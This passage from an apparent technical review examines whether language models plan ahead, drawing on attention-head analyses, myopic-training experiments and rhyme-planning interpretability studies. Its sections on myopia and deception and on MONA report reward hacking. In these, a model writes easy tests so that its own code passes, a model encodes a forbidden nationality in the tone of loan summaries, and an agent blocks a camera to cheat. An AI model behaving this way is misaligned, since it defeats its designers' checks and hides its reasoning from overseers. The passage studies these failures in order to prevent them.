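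For each head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences and then computed how much each sentence received from sentences at least four further on. To find heads that concentrate on a few sentences, they used kurtosis, which is large when a few values lie far from the rest:

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1n\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_k(a_k-\bar a)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention that sentence $k$ receives, and $\bar a$ is the average over all $n$ sentences. The kurtosis $\kappa$ is 8.1 if one sentence in ten gets all the attention, and 1 if five in ten share it equally. Bogdan and colleagues call heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads".

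The same heads tended to have high kurtosis on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis usually attended to the same sentences (an average correlation of 0.60), but the correlation was also fairly high for randomly chosen heads (0.45). Receiver heads attended most to sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations.

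This seems to support the preplan-and-anchor claim, and Li and colleagues present it as support. In their own model, 61 percent of the influence peaks found with receiver heads coincided with peaks found with global heads, compared with 22 percent by chance. But both sets of peaks come from the same attention maps, so the overlap shows that two ways of selecting heads lead to similar tokens, not whether those tokens have anything to do with planning.

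Position affects both studies. Later in a solution, the same total attention is divided among more sentences. If two sentences split all the attention equally early on, each gets half, but if ten do so later, each gets a tenth. But sentences near the end also have an advantage, because all the text that can attend to them is close by. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this second effect by leaving out pairs of sentences that were close together. They did not fully correct for position, but in exploratory checks they found no reason to think it invalidated their findings.

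They also disabled receiver heads while the model solved 32 problems. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers, though the two groups partly overlapped in the largest test. With no heads disabled, the model's accuracy was 64.1 percent.

| Heads disabled, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
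| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or other heads. Receiver heads do seem to matter more, but a clear difference appeared only after the experimenters disabled over a quarter of the model's heads. In the needle tests with retrieval heads, masking about 5 percent of heads was enough to ruin the results. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long solutions give a model many chances to correct errors or compensate for missing heads.

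It is also uncertain whether training for reasoning produces these heads. In the Qwen model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads as in the corresponding base model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no such difference.

### Resampling a written plan

To find out which sentences affect the answer, Bogdan and colleagues resampled the solutions. For a given sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else there. They then compared the final answers by KL divergence:

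$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is its replacement. The comparison uses only replacements that differ enough in meaning from the original. $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the final answer with the replacement.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first proposed 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is written 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The proportion of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model suggested converting the number to decimal first. The decimal value, 419,430, lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so the number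 has 19 binary digits.

Across the solutions, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than those that recalled facts or made calculations. In a simpler test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, calculations have the largest effect. This test misses much of the value of a plan, because a plan may change the answer only after the model has carried it out.

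A third method was to block all attention to one sentence in every layer and measure how much the token probabilities changed in each later sentence. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also measures effects that pass through other sentences. The average rank correlations between the methods were low.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
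| Attention from receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 |
| Resampling and blocked attention | 0.20 |
| Same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.22 means the ranking by attention accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the ranking by effect. Bogdan and colleagues point out that resampling is noisy and that the methods measure partly different things. The relationship was also positive in 18 of 20 solutions, so it is probably not due to chance. Still, attention from receiver heads is a poor substitute for resampling for finding out what a particular sentence does, though it takes less compute because it needs no further runs of the model.

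*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on how to keep others from training their own models on a reasoning model's output, later applied the attention score to a 7-billion-parameter relative of the same model. It treats high-scoring sentences as thought anchors, so it relies on the connection between attention and influence without testing it again. It also labels each sentence's type separately, because a high score does not show that a sentence states a plan.

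### Plans in the text and plans inside the model

The resampling results are good evidence that written plans guide a solution. Once "maybe I can calculate the value in decimal" is in the text, the model can read it and act on it at every later step, which only requires looking back at earlier text. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had already worked out any of the conversion when it wrote that sentence.

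The preplan claim concerns such hidden preparation, because it assumes that the model represents an anchor internally before writing any word of it. Testing the claim requires examining what the model has computed at the introductory token. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) takes this approach with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It fits a linear regression that predicts later parts of a response, up to 172 tokens ahead, from the model's internal vector at the current token. It treats successful prediction as a sign of forward planning and estimates how far the planning extends from how far ahead the prediction works.

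This method at least tests for information about later text, which attention distance does not. But the vector at the current position can help predict later text even if it wasn't computed for that purpose. In the jewel problem, a vector that represents "40 / 2" would help predict the "20" that follows and perhaps the "25" after that, because the later numbers depend on the earlier ones. Changing internal features and checking whether the later words change provides stronger evidence of a plan.

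## What myopia means, and why looking back differs from looking ahead

According to premise 5, a model that reasons over distant text is not myopic, and a model that attends only to recent tokens is. Whether this is true depends on which of the three senses of "myopic" we use, because a model can be myopic in one sense but not another.

### Three senses of myopia

A model with cognitive myopia does not think about the future at all. In chess, it would choose a move without considering how the opponent might reply.

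A model with value myopia, also called prediction myopia, gives no weight to future states or rewards. It may compute information about later tokens, but only when this helps it predict the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine use this sense of myopia in their definition.

A consequence-blind model ignores the effects of its own outputs. Suppose people ask a model whether a bank will fail, and a published "yes" would cause a run on the bank. A consequence-blind model would leave that effect out of its prediction.

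Models can also differ in how much of the future they take into account. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, such as a single reply, together with its reward. A model might make an early sentence slightly worse to improve the rest of the same reply, yet give no weight to its replies in other conversations. The deception that worries alignment researchers requires a model to give weight to later episodes, because the benefit comes only after training.

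### What training favors

Next-token pretraining works against cognitive myopia, because thinking about later text often helps predict the next token. For instance, working out which moves could follow helps predict a strong player's next chess move.

Pretraining also works against value myopia. Training lowers the total loss over all positions, and attention lets later positions use what earlier ones computed. If $h_i$ is a vector computed at position $i$ and $\ell_t$ is the loss at position $t$, a small change in $h_i$ affects the total loss as follows:

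$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\sum_t \ell_t=\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i}+\sum_{t>i}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_i}$$

The first term on the right is the effect on the prediction at position $i$ itself, and the sum is the effect on later predictions. Training takes both into account. Suppose one way of computing $h_i$ leads to a loss of 2.0 now and 3.0 later, while another leads to 2.1 now and 2.4 later. A value-myopic model would use the first, but training favors the second because its total loss is 4.5 instead of 5.0. The two losses conflict only because the model's capacity is limited. With enough capacity, it could achieve 2.0 now and 2.4 later.

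Consequence-blindness is different, because pretraining favors it. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change which tokens come next. Suppose "this" is followed by an ordinary word 9,999 times in 10,000, and once by a strange symbol and a long run of the letter "a". A model that steered toward predictable text might give the symbol a probability of 0.5 to reach the run after it. That would roughly halve the probabilities of the ordinary words and raise the loss by about 0.69 in almost every case, but the run would appear no more often than before.

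This reasoning assumes that the training text does not depend on the model, which is less true when the text includes the output of language models, especially earlier versions of the same one. Training incentives also don't guarantee how a model will behave in new situations.

In reinforcement learning on whole outputs, the model writes the text itself. In the simplest version, training changes the model's parameters in the direction

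$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $R(y)$ its reward, $J$ the average reward, and $\pi$ the probability the model gives to each token. The reward for the whole output multiplies the term for every token in it. This kind of training can therefore make an early token more probable because of what it led the model to write later.

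| Kind of myopia | Next-token pretraining | Reinforcement learning on whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Works against it | Works against it |
| Value, within one output | Works against it, through attention | Works against it, through the shared reward |
| Consequence-blindness | Favors it if the text is fixed | Works against it within an output |
| Value, across outputs | Gives little reason to depart from it | Gives little reason to depart from it if each output has its own reward |

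### Why researchers hoped myopia would prevent deception

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a post on an AI alignment forum, describes deception as giving up reward now for more reward later. The hope is that an agent that ignores future reward would never make this trade. If such an agent imitated a human, it would also never suggest an easy plan just to make the human simpler to imitate later.

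The post then tests this hope with a thought experiment. An agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 points in the next. Refraining resembles deception, since both give up a gain now for a larger one later. An agent that values only the current episode should always press the button, but the post describes several reasons why it might not.

One reason is that the agent may expect its earlier and later selves to reason as it does. If all press, each gains 1 point and loses 10 because its predecessor pressed, for a total of −9. If none press, each gets 0. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's choice may refrain, even though it values only its own episode.

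Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past that step, the expected loss exceeds the 1-point gain. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively in training because it may already be deployed.

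Myopia also does not determine the agent's goal. An agent could pursue the goal "do not press the button" with no regard for the future, and any series of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers the most worrying goals of this kind unlikely in practice. It also warns that training a model with short-term rewards may not make it think myopically.

The first two objections apply only to an agent that reasons about copies of itself or about its place in time. The post suggests designing agents that never reason this way, but notes that a capable agent might then change its own decision rules. One commenter argued that common reinforcement learning methods already discourage such cooperation between episodes, because they reward each action by the results of its own episode, but still considered uncertainty about place and time a notable concern.

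Consequence-blindness might offer a different kind of protection. A model that ignores the effects of its outputs has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown as a means to another end. But it might still seek power as an end in itself, or imitate a person who does.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

One current training method that uses this idea is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use it against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward for behavior its designers don't want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, such as making an evaluation easier before taking it.

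In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ should maximize the current reward plus expected later rewards:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)$$

The factor $\gamma$ can give later rewards less weight. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an approval term:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must judge the action without seeing how it turned out.

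In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. It was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Suppose easy tests earn 0.7 in the first step and lead to 1.0 in the second, while thorough tests earn 0.8 and lead to 0.6. Ordinary training favors the easy tests because it adds the rewards from both steps, giving 1.7 against 1.4. MONA favors the thorough tests because it compares only the first-step rewards, 0.8 against 0.7. In the actual experiment, ordinary training produced simple tests and programs that did badly on separate, higher-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward on its own tests but did better on the separate ones.

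In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The experimenters had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with concern. After training with MONA, the model's decisions did not change with the applicant's nationality.

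The loan experiment is also relevant to premise 5. Both versions of the model had to read the whole application to summarize it, so they could have looked equally far back. They differed in whether training had shaped the summary to serve a later decision.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge several limits. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, and it can keep a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. When they based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, reward hacking returned, because the approval again depended on outcomes. MONA also makes the model myopic only between steps, so the model may still plan ahead within a step, which can be a whole reply.

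*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, used a simple game in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. In the data released with MONA, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the original. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps instead of about a million, so they may have avoided cheating only because they had learned very little.

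Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking. That advice may need revisiting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes reward hacking progressing from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks, although evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

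### Four imagined models

Four imagined models show that a system can have long backward reach without regard for the future, and the reverse.

The first only copies. It searches the whole text for the last earlier place where the two most recent words appeared together and outputs whatever followed them. In the story of the hidden key, it would find "the blue" in the opening scene and output "pot", much as an induction head would. The second writes mysteries, and it rereads the opening chapter and mentions a locked cellar because a later chapter will need it. The third predicts each word from the previous two, using a table of frequencies. The fourth plays chess from a description of the current board in fewer than 100 tokens, and it chooses moves for their effects ten moves later.

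| Model | Backward reach | Regard for the future | Premise 5 implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Long | No | Not myopic (wrong) |
| Mystery writer | Long | Yes | Not myopic (right) |
| Two-word predictor | Short | No | Myopic (right) |
| Chess player | Short | Yes | Myopic (wrong) |

A model can reason over distant text solely to make its present prediction. Suppose a model answers "Which room is the key in?" with the single word "cellar" by combining two distant passages. It needn't consider anything after that word. A defender of premise 5 could object that the copier doesn't reason, as the premise requires, but this model does.

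Models that look far back may still tend to take future tokens into account, for example because long documents reward both. Researchers would need to measure the two separately to find out, since neither implies the other by definition.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Real models also anticipate words even when they have very little text to look back at. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, which the model hasn't written yet. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next.

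They call this planning only if there is evidence that an internal representation of "accountant" causes the model to produce that word later and also causes it to produce earlier words that fit, in this case "an". Being able to read "accountant" from the model's internal vectors is not enough.

Of five Qwen3 models, the two smallest always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 percent of cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen identified internal features that represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly, while multiplying them by five helped where it had failed. The changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the default.

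Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found similar anticipation in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They predicted the word after "a" or "an" from the model's internal vector just before the article. In the best layers, the right word was among their top five guesses about 90 percent of the time. When they changed the part of the vector that represents whether that word starts with a vowel sound, they reversed 84 to 90 percent of the model's choices between "a" and "an" in the best layers.

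Kim and Lee used only cases in which the model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so their 90 percent figure doesn't describe ordinary text. This selection may also explain why their models succeeded while the smallest Qwen3 models defaulted to "a". Still, the experiments that changed internal features are good evidence that models sometimes choose an article because of a word they expect to write.

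These results contradict the negative half of premise 5, if "myopic" means not thinking about the future. One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts has only 14 words, including a worked example, so no attention head could attend far back. The anticipation also reached only one word past the article. When the Qwen3 models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones produced a rhyme more than half the time but seldom adjusted the words before it to fit.

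### The dispute over the article case

In 2022, commenters in an online discussion of myopia disagreed about what a model's choice between "a" and "an" shows. One had given GPT-3 descriptions of animals. The model preferred "a" when the animal was a tiger, but was split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an" when it was an orangutan, possibly because many people write "a orangutan". The commenter argued that a myopic model could base its choice only on how common each article is, so GPT-3 could not be myopic. This test was weaker than the later experiments because, as the commenter admitted, the descriptions also differed in other ways.

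Others replied that a myopic model can also anticipate "orangutan", because doing so lowers its loss on the next token, "an". Nothing in the example suggests that the model predicted "an" less accurately in order to predict "orangutan" better.

The two sides were using "myopia" in different senses. The article case is evidence against cognitive myopia but is compatible with value myopia. The reply is more relevant to the safety argument, because the fear is that a deceptive model would give up something now for a later gain.

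Another commenter questioned whether value myopia is a useful idea for ideal predictors. Since the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a perfect predictor of the next token would also predict whole passages perfectly, and would never have to sacrifice one for the other. This agrees with the earlier example of two losses, where the conflict came from limited capacity.

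A further objection was that whether a model takes the rest of a sentence into account may have little to do with safety. A program can already compare many possible continuations and choose the one that is most probable as a whole. This would make the system less myopic within a sentence, but it would be surprising if it made it more dangerous.

### Which sense an attention map could bear on

An attention map gives mainly indirect evidence about value myopia. Within a single pass through the text, computation at one position can help later predictions only if attention carries its results forward, either directly or through intermediate positions. If no such path exists, the sum over later losses in the first formula is zero, and training does not push the model to compute anything at that position for the benefit of later tokens.

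The relevant part of the map is therefore the column for the earlier position. Weight in that column means that later predictions may use what the model computed there, but it doesn't show why the model computed it. In the story of the hidden key, the vector at the early "pot" might help predict the late "pot" even if it contains only what the model needed to predict the word right after the early "pot". To tell whether the model was also preparing for later predictions, we need to compare it with a model whose training gave it no reason to prepare.

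Attention maps provide even less evidence about the other two senses. At "Someone who handles financial records is", a head may attend to "financial records" whether or not the model has already inferred "accountant", so its map can't confirm or rule out cognitive myopia. Consequence-blindness depends on whether the model would choose differently if its outputs had different effects. An attention map can't show this because it only records where the model looked in one text.

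## Whether models compute for tokens they have not yet written

In the story of the hidden key, the vector at the early "pot" may help with the later prediction because training shaped it for that purpose, or only by coincidence. Wu, Morris and Levine call these explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. Pre-cached features don't help with the present prediction, and the model computes them because they will help with later ones. Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for the present prediction and that also happen to help with later ones. Suppose that at the early "pot" the model computes that the pot is a hiding place. This information is a breadcrumb if it helps predict the next words, "and told no one", and pre-cached if it is useless until someone looks for the key.

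### Training a model that cannot prepare

To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues trained models in a way that did not reward preparing for later tokens. In normal training, the loss at each position adjusts the computation at that position and, through attention, at earlier ones. A text of 64 tokens has 2,016 pairs of a loss and an earlier position.

Myopic training removes these adjustments to earlier positions. When a head reads an earlier position, the program treats the vector there as a constant in computing gradients from the loss at the later position. This doesn't change how the model computes its predictions, and its heads can still attend to any earlier token. The matrices that turn the earlier vectors into keys and values still learn from the later position's loss. The model can therefore learn to find useful information in earlier positions, but not to put anything there for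 later use.

A model is myopic in this sense if its parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss at position $i$. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but the formula lists them separately for each position, with the present position last. The condition means that, with the earlier computations held fixed, no other parameters would improve the present predictions overall. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to such a model under certain assumptions. One of these, strong convexity, does not hold for real transformers, so a model trained this way only approximates the ideal myopic one.

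The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss an unrestricted model can reach. A small gap means that preparing for later tokens brings little net benefit, but a model may still prepare a lot. For example, if preparation raises a model's loss on present predictions by 0.30 and lowers its loss on later ones by 0.32, the net benefit is 0.02. A second model, with changes of 0.01 and 0.03, gets the same net benefit but gives up far less on present predictions.

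The local myopia bonus measures how much a normally trained model could improve its present predictions if it kept its earlier vectors but stopped preparing for later tokens.

### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a signal that tells it which of two outputs to produce:

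$$y_n=\begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] x_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An efficient two-layer transformer computes $\sin(10x_n)$ in its first layer at every position, although the output at that position doesn't depend on it. Its second layer then reads the last ten sines and adds them up. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in the second layer, which is much harder with the same number of parameters.

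The table gives the error divided by $p$. A model that always outputs 0 scores 1.26.

| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models barely learned the task. With $p=0.01$, the chance that none of the next ten positions requires the sum is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, so most of the sines go unused. The normally trained model still learned to compute them.

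A linear regression could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the normal model's vectors after the first layer. It could not have computed the sine from $x_n$ alone, because the two are almost uncorrelated. This is clear evidence that transformers can pre-cache when doing so improves performance on a task.

Both ways of solving the task attend to the same ten positions in the second layer. A model that computed the sines in advance and one that computed them only when needed could therefore have identical attention maps in that layer.

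### What GPT-2 loses without preparation

Models may benefit less from computing ahead for later tokens on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages from a question-answering dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. To estimate the local myopia bonus, they trained a separate model that received the vectors for earlier tokens from the finished normal model and only had to make the current prediction. As a baseline, they trained a model whose attention heads received no information from earlier tokens.

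| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Present predictions only, with the normal model's earlier vectors | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Looking back lowers the normal model's loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05. It lowers the myopic model's loss by 5.33 − 3.40 = 1.93, which is 94 percent as much. A model whose training never rewarded preparation for later tokens therefore gets almost all the benefit of looking back, so looking far back is by itself weak evidence against value myopia.

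Wu and colleagues estimate a myopia gap of 0.12 and a local myopia bonus of 0.02 for GPT-2 small. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what the model does, and that it loses very little accuracy on the current token by computing for later ones.

Some readers on an online alignment forum thought this conclusion was too strong. One argued that the 0.12 gap in loss is the more relevant number and is not trivial. The objection has some force, because a gap of that size means that the myopic model typically gives the right token a probability 11 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the myopic model gives a 64-token passage a probability about 2,000 times lower.

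The gap is more useful for judging how much a model benefits from preparation. The bonus is more relevant to the worry about deception, although both numbers measure accuracy within a single text.

### Larger models and longer texts

In 64-token passages, no head can attend more than 63 tokens back, so the 94 percent figure doesn't cover cases like the hidden key. Even within this range, the myopic model's disadvantage depended on position. On a sample from old books, it predicted better than the normal model at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but it soon fell behind as the earlier text grew longer. The disadvantage might be greater in a text of several thousand tokens, but the experiment didn't test passages that long.

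Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, again on 64-token passages. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap in loss between myopic and normal training grew with model size. They describe pre-caching as no longer negligible in the largest models.

These models started from normally trained versions because the 640 million tokens of new text were too few to train the larger ones from scratch. A model that had already learned to pre-cache may have kept some of the features involved during myopic training, in which case the experiment understates the gap.

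Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had earlier found a similar trend in informal experiments. They trained four normal and four myopic models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training reduced performance only slightly in the smallest model and more in larger ones. They published no numbers and warned against treating the result as strong evidence, but it agrees with the Pythia experiments. Another forum reader guessed that myopic training with as much computation as GPT-4's training might produce a model only as good as GPT-3, but nobody appears to have tested this.

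How much a model computes for later tokens depends on the task as well as the model's size. Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers padded with zeros. Their results suggest that the normal model uses the padding positions to compute parts of the answer in advance, and that a myopic model may be unable to do so. The average gap between normal and myopic models can therefore be small on ordinary text even if normal models prepare extensively when a task requires it.

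### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are better suited to testing whether a model has prepared a particular word than a loss averaged over many texts, which can't show this. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the first line and also make sense in the second. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation. A model that improvises writes the second line one token at a time and chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end, whereas a model that plans internally represents the rhyming word from early on, and this representation influences the words leading up to it.

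Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a representation in Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic writes that its researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

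To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward networks using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as the word "rabbit". They then calculated which active features contributed to the output and drew the connections as a graph.

Features for the rhyme sound were active at "it", the last word of the first line. They activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped produce the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

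They tested this explanation by changing features in the original model:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, trying each token position separately. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.
- The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier word "like". With those features suppressed, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which needs no comparison.
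- In 25 randomly chosen poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases.

In one of these poems, the first line ended in "gentle light" and the second originally ended in "peaceful night". With "green" added, the second line ended in "the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it ended in "a lone white rabbit". The model adjusted the rest of the line as well as its last word.

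These interventions give much stronger evidence of planning than the preplan-and-anchor study of written reasoning, which inferred it from attention distance. But the 70 percent figure measures how often the model follows a plan that someone inserts, and the model may make its own plans less often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may sometimes improvise. They also caution that their published cases are a biased sample, since their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

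The plan does not require attention over long distances. If each word is one token, "rabbit" is the seventh token after the line break. The model chooses it at "starving", six tokens after the break, and chooses "like" at "was", three tokens after. Heads that attend directly to the line break from these positions look back only six and three tokens. An analysis that treated the last 64 tokens as local would capture all this attention but classify it as local, even though the model had represented "rabbit" before writing any of the line.

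### What the tracing method leaves out about attention

The transcoder replaces only the feed-forward networks. Lindsey and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed at the values the model produced on the prompt. Their graphs can therefore show how information about "rabbit" moves from the line break to the end of the second line, but not why a head attended to the line break.

The graph omits a step that matters when the model gives the opposite of "small" in French. Features for the idea of an opposite seem to help produce "large" partly by changing where heads attend.

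Rhyming can depend on a similar step. Hanna and Ameisen also build their graphs with fixed attention, but they ran additional experiments on how Qwen3 models find a rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause heads to attend to the end of the first line. These heads retrieve features for the sound of that line's ending, such as "rhymes with -ayed", and the model then selects a word with that sound.

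The Qwen3 models' behavior is closer to improvisation than to what Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit". They mostly retrieve a sound when they reach the rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had already represented a specific word and adjusted the line to fit it. In both cases, information from the end of the first line reaches the end of the second, and an attention map could show a head attending to the same position from the same distance.

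### Planning a word or looking up a sound

To test whether the Qwen3 models also adjusted the earlier words, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and added those of another rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The intervention was fairly effective, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time without it.

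They then removed the last word from each second line and had the model generate it again with the same features still changed. If the model had adjusted the line to fit the new rhyme, it should have been better at producing that rhyme after the changed line than after the original one. It did about equally well after both. So the features influenced the final word, but there was little sign that the model had adjusted the rest of the line to fit it.

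A larger set of experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found evidence of planning in all of them. They worked with ten groups of rhyming words. To change a rhyme, they averaged the model's vectors over first lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token:

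$$s=1.5\,\big(\bar x_{\text{new rhyme}}-\bar x_{\text{old rhyme}}\big)$$

In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers pushed it toward words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The wording began to change several words before the rhyme.

They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, so that nothing in the prompt indicated a rhyme, and had each model complete the second line again. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before it must have favored that rhyme. For example, "light" is a natural continuation of "bathed in a golden" even without the first line.

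The two papers used different tests, so their results may be compatible. A model can steer a line toward a rhyme by adjusting the whole line or only the last two or three words. Hanna and Ameisen found some features in larger Qwen3 models that adjust only these last words. For example, a feature for "night" can be active before the model writes "in the night". Maar and colleagues similarly found that rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B affected the next word mostly toward the end of the line. Planning a short phrase seems to be much more common than planning a whole line.

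Changing the last word of the first line is also weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. That word's vector contains its sound, so replacing the sound of "sick" with that of "pain" is similar to changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to this change, even one that looks for a rhyme only at the end of the next line.

### Which position holds the rhyme

The line break is more informative than the last word of the first line because it has no sound of its own. If rhyme information at the line break affects the last word of the second line, the model must have moved that information there from the first line. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all their models by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

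Ma and Rui (2026) examined this in *Where's the Plan?*, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the future rhyming word from the model's vector at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. Probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies on ordinary text, but did much better on couplets. The probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, and this gap increased with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion.

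A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence requires no planning. In couplets, attention heads at the line break may copy the sound of the last word into the vector there without the model using it.

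Ma and Rui therefore ran each model on pairs of prompts whose first lines ended differently, for example in "fright" and "fear". They replaced the vectors at one position in the "fright" run with those from the "fear" run, then counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the vectors in all layers.

| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
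|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

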